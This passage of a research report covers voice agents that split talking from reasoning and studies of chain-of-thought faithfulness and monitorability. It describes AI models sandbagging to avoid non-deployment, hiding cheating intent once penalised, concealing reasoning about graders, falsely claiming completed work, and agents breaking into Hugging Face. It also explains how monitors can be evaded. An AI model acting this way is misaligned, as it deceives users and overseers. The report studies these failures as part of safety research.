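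This rule is flawed because the Reasoner writes the record, so until the Reasoner catches up, the Talker has no signal to wait. This is why the Talker improvised a plan for noise and light in the bedroom. Christakopoulou and colleagues call such replies snap judgments and illustrate them with a sample conversation, but they don't measure how often they happen.

### How GPT-Live divides the work

OpenAI brought the division to a mass audience in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which now runs ChatGPT's voice mode. In the original voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it out. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did all three jobs with a single model but had to wait until the user stopped speaking. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to talk, keep listening, interrupt or call a tool. When a question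 needs a web search or longer reasoning, it delegates the work to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a system with two separate paths. One carries audio between the user and the voice model, and nothing else may delay it. The other handles delegated reasoning, tool use and record-keeping, so a slow search delays only its own result. To save time, the system opens a session with the background model as soon as the call begins and loads the conversation into it before the voice model sends its first request.

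The two models therefore share little beyond the conversation. Pipecat is a software framework for building voice agents, and its documentation describes the handover when developers connect GPT-Live to a model of their choice. The voice model signals that it is handing work over but doesn't name a task. Pipecat then sends the background model a transcript of everything since the last handover, and the background model has to infer the request from it.

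The result comes back as text. OpenAI gives developers three channels into the voice model: instructions, quiet context, and updates that the model speaks in its own words. Quiet context is limited to 500 tokens and isn't a request for speech, but OpenAI warns that it can affect what the model says later and is "not a secrecy boundary".

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) includes a short program that connects the voice model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program asks Codex to examine a codebase and answer in "two short spoken sentences", then passes on only the final response. Codex might read forty files and reject several explanations before settling on one, but the voice model would receive only the conclusion and whatever reasons fit into two sentences.

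A developer can choose to send more than that, or less. If the delivery company used GPT-Live to take calls about parcel 14, it could put the penalty rates in a spoken update, put them in quiet context, or leave them out. Suppose it put them in quiet context and told the model not to mention them, and the model blamed high volumes. The speaker model would then be giving a false reason despite having the true one, so "lying" would be a much better description than it was when the model had received only five words.

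### What the speaker says while it waits

GPT-Live can acknowledge the request, chat, or take another question while the background model works. In its developer guide, OpenAI warns that a spoken "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any work has started, because GPT-Live produces the words and the request to start work as separate outputs. OpenAI also tells developers to have GPT-Live wait for the result before it states a price or confirms a booking, and not to let it guess in the meantime.

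Background work can also continue after a caller interrupts the assistant, according to OpenAI, and the developer's program decides whether to cancel it. A caller who says "stop, don't book that" might hear the assistant fall silent while the booking goes through. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* therefore advises developers to track the transcript, the audio actually played and the progress of background tasks separately. Cicero had a similar weakness, since it computed its messages and its orders on different machines.

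Anyone who monitors these conversations through text reads a reconstructed transcript. The ChatGPT chat window and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure are built for user and assistant messages that alternate, but people on a call talk over each other. Uberti and Malkani describe a server that infers whose turn it is to speak and divides the speech into messages. It may revise the newest message as more speech arrives, and it may not record a brief "mm hmm" as a message. In an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), Uberti said the team had to rethink how it feeds voice data to the safety systems.

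### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports content-safety tests run with delegation switched on, as it is for users. OpenAI used recordings that people had agreed to share and synthetic speech written to probe difficult cases, then graded the models' replies in areas such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. The new models generally did as well as their predecessors or better. The larger model's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which was not a statistically significant difference.

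OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could contribute to severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, and "High" is the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. According to the card, the company's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither voice model could plausibly be High in any of these areas "when operating without delegation". That finding doesn't cover ordinary use, in which the voice model can pass a hard question about chemistry to GPT-5.5. For delegated work, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the model that does it. Automated monitors can also interrupt or end a call, and at launch the voice models couldn't run code themselves.

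Each choice is reasonable by itself. Content tests should match what users encounter, and it is useful to know that the voice model adds little dangerous ability of its own. But a caller interacts with the combined system, and "not High" applies only to its less capable part.

The inherited safeguards also leave a gap, because they cover what GPT-5.5 reads and writes but not how the voice model rewords it. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together. GPT-5.5 replies that the combination is safe below a certain dose, and the voice model leaves out the dose to keep its answer short. GPT-5.5's text was correct, and a filter that checks the speech for forbidden content may find nothing wrong, so someone would have to compare the speech with the text to catch the error.

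The system card reports no test of whether replies matched what the background model had returned. Its graders judged whether replies were safe. The September announcement of the developer version includes a closer test, which scores spoken answers to requests full of pauses and self-corrections by how well each answer matches the intended one. But a low score could mean either that the background model got the answer wrong or that the voice model garbled a correct one.

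OpenAI's ability scores don't settle this either. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2%, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 75.2%, compared with 0.7% for its predecessor. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* attributes the gains to delegation, since earlier live models had to answer on their own. Delegation very likely explains most of the improvement, especially on BrowseComp.

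The comparison changes several things at once, though. GPT-Live-1 is a new voice model, and OpenAI ran it at its highest setting, which pairs it with GPT-5.5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. According to the newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, OpenAI published comparisons only with GPT-Live-1's predecessor. To isolate the effect of delegation, OpenAI would need to test GPT-Live-1 on the same questions with delegation off. To measure how much is lost between the two models, it would also need GPT-5.5 Thinking's score when it answers the questions directly. Even then, a multiple-choice answer is one of only a few options, so almost any interface can transmit it, and a high score is little evidence that the reasons for an answer would also get through.

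### An interaction model with a thinker behind it

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, had announced a similar design in May 2026. Its *Interaction Models* describes an interaction model that stays in constant exchange with the user and a background model that handles sustained reasoning and tools. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, the interaction model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. It has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time. Its replies begin after 0.40 seconds, compared with at least 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier voice model for developers.

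The background model receives the same conversation as the interaction model. When its results arrive, the interaction model brings them up at a moment that suits what the user is doing. This makes the conversation smoother than announcing them immediately would, but it also lets the interaction model control when the user hears a result. If the background model detects that the user is about to delete the wrong file, the warning could come too late.

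The company defends its design by citing Sutton's bitter lesson and arguing that general models will overtake the small hand-built components that detect when a person has finished speaking. OpenAI removed the same components from GPT-Live. Yet both companies then introduced a new division between quick conversation and slow reasoning. So far, the pressure to merge parts into one network has been strongest for listening and speaking, which have to be timed together.

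### What passes between the parts

The labels "Thinker" and "Talker" can be misleading, because in some systems the Thinker both decides what to say and chooses the words. In JD.com's *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the Thinker writes the entire reply, along with instructions about tone and markers for a laugh or a sigh, and the Talker only turns this into speech. The paper describes an "information bottleneck at the interface", but this refers to the loss of the exact pitch and hesitation in the user's voice, which text can't carry. Because the Thinker chooses every word, this bottleneck separates the agent's reasons from its report much less than the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Live does.

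LTS-VoiceAgent passes a structured summary to a Speaker, which composes the answer. While the user is talking, a background Thinker keeps updating three fields: a corrected version of the user's words, the important quantities, and a plan for solving the problem. The Speaker receives the quantities and plan from the Thinker's previous round, so it never has to wait. If the plan is clear, the Speaker follows it. Otherwise it works out its own approach from the conversation, and the user can't tell which happened.

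LTS-VoiceAgent answered in about 0.2 seconds. On a varied set of spoken reasoning tasks, its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 55.0% for a model that didn't reason and 73.8% for one that reasoned at length after the user had finished. It therefore kept about 90% of the gain from reasoning at length. It kept 36% of the gain on the mathematics word problems, and only 18% on the competition mathematics and graduate science. Some of this loss probably comes from the shorter time for thinking, not from the summary, but the quick, confident answers to very hard questions still reflected rather little of the reasoning those questions called for.

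*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of errors at the handover. While the user speaks, the system can start a Thinker every half second, which reads the partial transcript and may search or place an order before the user finishes. When the user stops, a separate model called the Responder receives the finished notes and tool results as text, makes any missing tool calls, and answers. In 4.0% of recordings, the answer relied on wrong or outdated results even though the system had made the correct tool call.

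One of these users wanted a coffee maker for at most $50. The system put a $99.99 model in the shopping cart before the user had finished stating the budget, then searched again and found one for $40. It told the user that the cheaper machine was in the cart but gave the total as $99.99. The corrected search hadn't undone the purchase step, and the Responder had mixed the two results into one account. Its report of the system's action was unfaithful even though it had the relevant facts.

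The test had only 100 recordings, so 4.0% means four cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. The setup is also unusually demanding because the Thinker acts on half-finished sentences. A system that waits for the full request would avoid the coffee-maker error. But giving the Responder more of the Thinker's completed work didn't clearly improve its answers. On a set of 1,312 factual questions, the Responder reused the Thinker's search results three to four times as often as in a comparison system, depending on which of three models served as Responder. The share of correct answers changed by less than three percentage points with each model, and fell with one of them.

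### Thinking aloud

Some researchers fill the silence while a system reasons with speech about the problem. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which a model with about 7 billion parameters reasons through a question while a 0.5-billion-parameter model produces short remarks. The small model uses the reasoning model's hidden states, not its written reasoning, and another layer converts those states into a form the small model can use. The average silence during reasoning fell from 12.82 seconds to 0.36, and accuracy on spoken mathematics was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that reasoned in silence.

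The system produces the first of these remarks from the user's question alone, before the reasoning begins. That remark therefore can't be a live account of the reasoning, though a listener could easily take all of them for one. In one example, a user asks how many fish have disappeared from a pond that held 7 goldfish and 12 catfish and now holds 15 fish. The system says it needs to figure out how many are missing and restates the numbers. By the time it has finished speaking, the reasoner has the answer, so the system cancels the two later remarks, and the only one the user hears contains no reasoning about the solution.

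Later remarks do draw on the reasoning, and they can reveal a mistake in it. Ao and colleagues give another example as a possible future use, and users can't yet interrupt their system to correct it in this way. A woman is rowing to a shore 64 seconds away, and her boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet. The reasoner treats "64 seconds" as a typing error for 64 feet, and the small model speaks this assumption aloud. The user corrects it, and the system arrives at 80 feet and 16 liters. Without the remark, the user would probably have heard only a wrong total.

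The remarks aren't meant to expose the full reasoning, and nobody measured how closely they match it. Ao and colleagues observed that the remarks were generally consistent with the final answers, but this is weak evidence that the remarks reflect the reasoning, because the answers may have followed the remarks. The researchers had another language model rewrite the final answers in the training examples to agree with the remarks, and when the system runs, the reasoner reads what the small model has said before it writes its answer.

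This also gives the speaker some influence over the decision. A false statement from the small model can push the reasoner toward an answer consistent with it. The effect on accuracy was small in these tests, about two percentage points on the multi-step problems, but a wrong remark about a mathematics problem has no social consequences. An assistant that has already told a caller "I think we can refund that" is under more pressure to approve the refund.

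In 50 test cases, listeners preferred the talking version 85% of the time and found it more responsive 99% of the time. As with the Frogger agent's explanations, this preference shows that the speech is pleasant, but it could still be uninformative. Passing hidden states also removes the one advantage of a text interface, because a person can't check what the small model received by reading lists of numbers. The same problem arises whenever a model reasons in hidden states.

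### Robots reverse the roles

In most robots that use language models, the language model talks, reads the request and plans, while a faster module, called a policy, turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how the two should work together, using simulated robots.

The researchers added a constant error to the robot's movements, so its hand kept drifting to one side. The policy alone then completed 9% of its tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, controlling the robot directly through code, completed 53%, but a typical success took over two minutes. When Opus only watched and advised while the policy moved the arm, the pair completed 87%, and a typical success took 55 seconds.

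The policy had learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the milk", but not corrections such as "push right, slightly". Adding such corrections to its instructions reduced success under a randomly chosen drift from 42% to 16%. The researchers had to train the part of the policy that produces movements to respond to corrections supplied through a separate channel. Even a clear new task could fail if the policy had already started on the wrong object. It then completed the new task only 7% of the time, so RoboThink makes the robot retrace its movements before it starts again.

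The language model in such a robot can usually describe the goal faithfully, because it chose or checked the goal itself. Its account of the movements is less reliable. It detects the drift as an outside engineer would, by comparing a table of commanded movements with the movements that followed. It can make a good inference about why the arm swung left, but it has no record of how the policy chose that motion. Its description of the current action can also match the plan but not the movement, as when it reports "I'm fetching the milk" while the hand is closing on the cream cheese.

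Voice assistants and robots both need to respond many times faster than a large model can reason, so engineers have a fast component handle the immediate response while the large model reasons in the background. The fast component produces speech in a voice assistant and controls movement in a robot. Neither division matches the separation between language and thought that brain researchers describe.

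### What sits behind the voice

These products confirm part of the forecast, because developers are building agents in which one component talks and another does the harder thinking, and selling them to very large numbers of people. They also support the argument that a planner would use an existing voice. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live's voice and lets them connect it to any model, agent or service. The delivery company could already connect its scheduling program, as long as something first converted the schedule into text.

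The component behind the voice is usually another language model. OpenAI uses GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in that role, and DeepMind's sleep coach used the same Gemini model for both talking and deciding. This fits Drexler's forecast of general models in specialized roles much better than LeCun's or Byrnes's expectation of a different kind of planner. Developers could also usually have the background model explain its decisions in words. They chose the short messages in today's products for speed and convenience, so these are easier to fix than a planner that can't express its reasons in words.

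GPT-Live, the voice model, also does some of the deciding. It chooses which questions to hand over to GPT-5.5 and answers the rest in the same voice. A user who hears a confident reply about a tax deadline can't tell whether GPT-5.5 looked it up or GPT-Live answered from memory. Evaluators would have to test how GPT-Live chooses which questions to hand over, as well as the handover itself.

The division may not last in its present form. Faster models would shorten the silences, though a web search or a two-minute calculation would still leave a gap. One model could also think and talk at once. *Heartbeat Thinking* describes an earlier system, AsyncReasoning, that coordinates a thinking stream and a writing stream through shared internal state. A product built that way could keep the conversation going without a second model, but its developers would no longer be able to log a text message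 between the two streams.

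## Experiments on reasoning written in words

When one model does both the thinking and the talking, no messages pass between components. But the model usually writes out its reasoning, and researchers can compare this text with what the model does. Written reasoning is close to the best case for an honest account of a decision, because the same model makes the decision and writes the account. If these accounts are often wrong, there is little reason to expect more accurate ones from a separate speaker model.

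### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up why a model chose an answer, so they supply a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

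In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Five of the kinds were pieces of text, and these switched the model's answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

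How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinions, and 35.5% for statements that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation. A monitor would therefore be better at detecting blatant cheating than a tendency to agree with people.

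These rates, and the ranking of the models, depend heavily on how the cases are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 cases in two other ways. A keyword search gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%, and a keyword search with three language models judging the unclear cases gave 82.6%. The combined method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while Sonnet ranked it seventh. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an acknowledgment. For example, a model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" has mentioned the hint without presenting it as a reason. By every method, in at least one case in six, the model did not acknowledge the hint that had caused its answer.

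In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 leading models on over 9,000 cases. The models almost never mentioned hints unprompted, but said they had noticed them when asked. Mehta concludes that models see the information and choose not to report it. That may be too strong, because models that were forced to report hints also reported hints that didn't exist, so a model's agreement that it noticed a hint is weak evidence that it did. GPT-4o similarly accepted a false assumption when Lera-Leri and colleagues asked it about degree plans.

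Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer meant for the user. Keyword searches found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but many answers may simply have been short, because the prompt told the models to select one option and didn't ask for reasons. Even so, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions of the hint.

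### Editing the reasoning

A hint test can show that a cause is missing from the written reasoning, but not whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the model takes the second route, its written reasoning may look sensible even though it had no effect on the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

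Suppose the delivery company used a language model as its scheduler, and the model wrote that delaying parcel 14 scores 370 and delivering it on time scores 410 (lower is better), so the parcel should wait. A researcher changes 370 to 470 and lets the model continue. If the model then chooses to deliver on time, the number in the text affected its decision. If it still delays the parcel, it may have taken the shortcut, or it may have detected the error and corrected it without comment, as capable models often can.

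*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists other standard edits. Researchers can ask for the answer before the model has reasoned, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and if that changes the answer, the model was relying on something in the wording that a human reader would overlook.

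Young cites earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the written reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. That makes sense, because a model can answer an easy question directly but may have to work through a hard one in writing. This also suggests a reason for optimism, since a dangerous plan too complicated to work out without writing would have to appear in the text, where a monitor could find it.

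*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens this argument. In its tests of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, monitors still failed on some cases where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. A model can depend on the text for one part of a problem and leave out the part a monitor is looking for. For example, the scheduler might have to write out its driving times but not why it considers a particular customer unimportant. The researchers chose datasets that were difficult for monitors, so the result shows that such failures happen, but not that they are common.

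### Comparing the explanation with the circuit

A more direct method is to trace the computation inside the model and compare it with the model's own description. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features activated others. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95.

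When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic, so the two did not have to match.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a general problem with asking a model to explain an answer it has already given. The model runs a new computation that starts from that answer and may never use the internal information that produced it. If the explanation omits a cause of the answer, the new computation may not have used any information about that cause, or it may have used it without mentioning it. More transcripts can't settle which happened, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity.

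The explanation in the addition example came after the answer, so it doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable. Anthropic found that such reasoning was accurate in some cases and not in others. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the written ones. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. If the user suggested an answer, Claude worked backward from it to find steps that led to it.

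The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the two addition paths. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. These are case studies of one model, and they don't measure how often explanations are wrong.

### Incomplete but still useful

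A monitor needs enough information to tell whether a model is doing something wrong, not a full account of the model's computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of an agent's behavior from what the monitor can observe. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is perfectly faithful.

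The monitorability score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Hint tests need an extra correction because a model might have chosen the hinted option anyway. Suppose a model follows a hint in 80% of runs and guesses among four options in the rest. It will pick the hinted option in 85% of runs, compared with 25% if it had no hint and always guessed. Researchers see only these two figures, so they can be sure that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or 71%. The hint actually caused 94% of them, but the test requires a monitor to flag only the 71% that the data can establish.

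Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it different parts of a model's output. The monitor did much better with only the written reasoning than with only the actions and final answers. In one example, a model had been told it wouldn't be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should choose a wrong option. Its final answer alone would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Follow-up questions also helped, provided the monitor could read the reasoning behind the model's replies.

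The monitor did worst when misbehavior required little thought. Some tasks were impossible because the tools failed or a needed image was missing, and the model only had to claim that it had done the work, which it could do without planning the lie in writing. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related result from another benchmark, where monitoring worked less well when a planted cue mainly changed the final answer than when a condition shaped the reasoning. Most hint studies use cues that a model can copy, so they may exaggerate how easily a model could hide a long and complicated plan.

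Developers can't treat evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful as evidence that it can be monitored, or the reverse. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. On questions about security flaws, probes and experiments that disabled parts of the models' activity gave evidence that information inside the models influenced their answers. However, a monitor that was also given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common label. On factual questions with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

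Monitoring written reasoning is useful in practice, despite its gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. But written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

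### Whether a model can disguise its reasoning

A model that knows about a monitor might try to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports tests of a simpler skill: solving a problem while following an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to each sentence. The tests covered 13 models and over 13,000 tasks, and success rates for leading models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

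Larger models were somewhat better at this, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made models worse. One small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

These results are reassuring about one way monitoring could fail, but the tests don't measure the real danger directly. A model could be bad at avoiding capital letters in its reasoning and still be good at hiding a harmful plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models could control their reasoning with how easily they could be monitored, and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. A model also doesn't need to disguise its reasoning if it can do the important part without writing it down, as Astra can on many tasks.

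OpenAI now treats a model's control over its reasoning as an early warning sign and said it would report the scores with future leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. This seems sensible, since a sudden rise would be worrying even if a low score proves little.

### Pressure on the visible text

Once a monitor can detect bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, developers might be tempted to penalize them during training. Suppose a model gets a reward for passing a coding test and a penalty whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. It can avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly or by cheating without saying so in its reasoning. If the problem is too hard to solve honestly, only the second option earns the full reward, so training makes it more likely.

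OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models often stated openly that they intended to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another language model could flag these statements. When training strongly penalized such statements, however, models learned to hide the intention and continued to misbehave. OpenAI has since committed to not directly training the written reasoning of its leading models in this way.

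Companies have sometimes accidentally let the programs that grade their models during training read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its grading programs had this access, which affected 1.5% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes earlier incidents at Anthropic, including another technical error that affected Opus 4.6.

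OpenAI found no measurable effect on its graders' scores and little change in its models' monitorability. It has also built a system to detect such mistakes automatically. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. But rare, important changes may not show up in average scores. Suppose a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader lowered its reward each time. That would be only 15 of every million episodes overall, too few to noticeably change an average. With enough training, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the mistake had suppressed worrying statements like this.

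Avoiding direct training pressure on the reasoning may not be enough, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer. If training makes a model stop mentioning something in its answers, it may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. Redwood Research thinks this spillover is plausibly more dangerous than accidentally grading the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that reasoning can also become less informative when the training reward fails to capture what the developers want.

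Some of this damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages reasoning that keeps details distinguishing one output from another. The method restored much of the monitorability of models that researchers had deliberately degraded, including models that had learned under direct pressure from a monitor. It also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three safety benchmarks. Because the improvement depends on the training objective, developers who train for monitorability need separate tests to check that the model hasn't just learned to write text that scores well.

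Those tests can't rely on text alone, as a finding about Claude Mythos shows. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic found evidence that, in some training episodes, the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work while mentioning none of this in its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment. Anthropic was unsure how much its accidental exposure of the model's reasoning had affected the model, so the finding can't be confidently attributed to that mistake.

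### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Users often can't read a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose, for safety reasons, to show users of its reasoning models summaries instead of the original text. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide the text, since competitors could use it to train their own models. The summary is usually written by a separate language model, which is a speaker model in the sense used here. Its interface message is the whole written reasoning, which is far more detailed than "parcel 14, two days late".

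*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries of hidden reasoning with the reasoning itself and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long and sometimes didn't match it. This is what one would expect if a less capable model had written the summaries.

Each step also loses information. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the real cause of an answer 70% of the time, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. The user then learns the cause only 56% of the time. A more careful summarizer can keep more of the mentions, but it can't make the reasoning mention the cause more often.

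Whether a summary is good enough also depends on what the reader wants to know. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation in which readers used summaries or full reasoning to predict whether an answer was correct. The benefit of either varied a lot with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the original question. A summary that is adequate for spotting a wrong answer in mathematics might be useless for spotting a hidden motive, because a summarizer looking for the main steps could easily drop a brief remark about deceiving the user.

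OpenAI's monitors read the full reasoning, so sharing only summaries mainly limits outsiders. For example, Guan and colleagues left several Gemini and Claude models out of their comparison because the companies shared only summarized reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the original text, since outsiders otherwise can't check a company's claims about how monitorable its model is.

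### When the speaker is a separate model

In products such as GPT-Live, the background model is a language model that can write out its reasoning, so the experiments apply to it directly. The voice model adds a further step, much like a summary. The experiments apply less well to a decision module that doesn't reason in words, such as the delivery company's scheduling program.

The hint test is the easiest to adapt. The company could rerun the scheduler with a service contract for parcel 14's customer to confirm that the low penalty rate had caused the delay, then check whether the speaker model's explanation mentioned the rate. The percentages from the hint studies are weak evidence of how often it would do so, because the models in those studies had the hint in their own input.

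The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning doesn't apply to a language model that only communicates another system's decisions. A language model may need written reasoning to reach a decision of its own. In a delivery system, for example, a scheduler has already chosen the route when the speaker model writes to the customer, so changing the letter would not change the delivery. The exceptions are systems such as the one Ao and colleagues built, in which the reasoning model reads the speaker model's output before answering.

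OpenAI's results on control concern a model's reasoning, so they don't apply to what a speaker model tells users. Developers train language models to follow instructions about what they say to users, so a speaker model can easily avoid a word or leave out a reason. Developers also can't protect the speaker's text from training pressure by grading only the final output, because that text is the final output.

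*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model's access to its own internal states lets it learn to describe them better than explanation methods that rely on other models. If it does, a separate speaker would have another disadvantage in explaining the decision module, even with a complete record of the module's activity.

But a separate interface message makes one useful experiment easy. The company could keep the customer's question the same and change only the reason in the message, from a low penalty rate to a broken-down van. If the speaker model still gave high volumes as the reason, the company would know that the explanation hadn't come from the scheduler.

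## Experiments on reasoning that is not written in words

If an agent's decision module works through a problem in numbers without writing anything down, a monitor has to interpret the numbers or rely on what the agent does. In 2026 several groups tested how much harder this makes monitoring. They mostly used small language models with downloadable weights, so they could examine the models' internal activity and compare designs that do more or less of their reasoning in text.

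### Two designs

An ordinary language model converts its final hidden state into a word, then reads that word as input for the next step. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes a design called Coconut, which instead uses the hidden state itself as the next input. The model does this for a few steps, then writes its answer in words.

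Suppose John writes 20 pages a day and wants to know how many days he needs to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in text writes 3 × 400 = 1,200 and then 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60. A Coconut-style model writes only "The answer is 60". If it worked out the 1,200 on the way, that number exists only as a pattern in its hidden states.

Nobody can write down the correct hidden states for a model to copy, so developers train these models indirectly. In a method called CODI, one model acts as both teacher and student. It writes out its reasoning steps as the teacher and uses hidden states instead as the student. Training moves the student's internal state just before the answer closer to the teacher's. A variant called SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each hidden state into the written step it replaced.

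The other design, looping, keeps the writing but does more computation before each word. Let E turn text into numbers, M be the model's stack of layers, and O turn the result into probabilities for the next word. A model that loops T times computes

F_T = O ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ E, with M applied T times.

A looped model runs the same layers several times, which makes it deeper without making it larger. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose 48 layers run four times, for an effective depth of 192. Developers have a commercial reason to build looped models. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power.

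A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and the Ouro models often write thousands of tokens per problem, but the concern is that looped models will need to write less. After press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses looping, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

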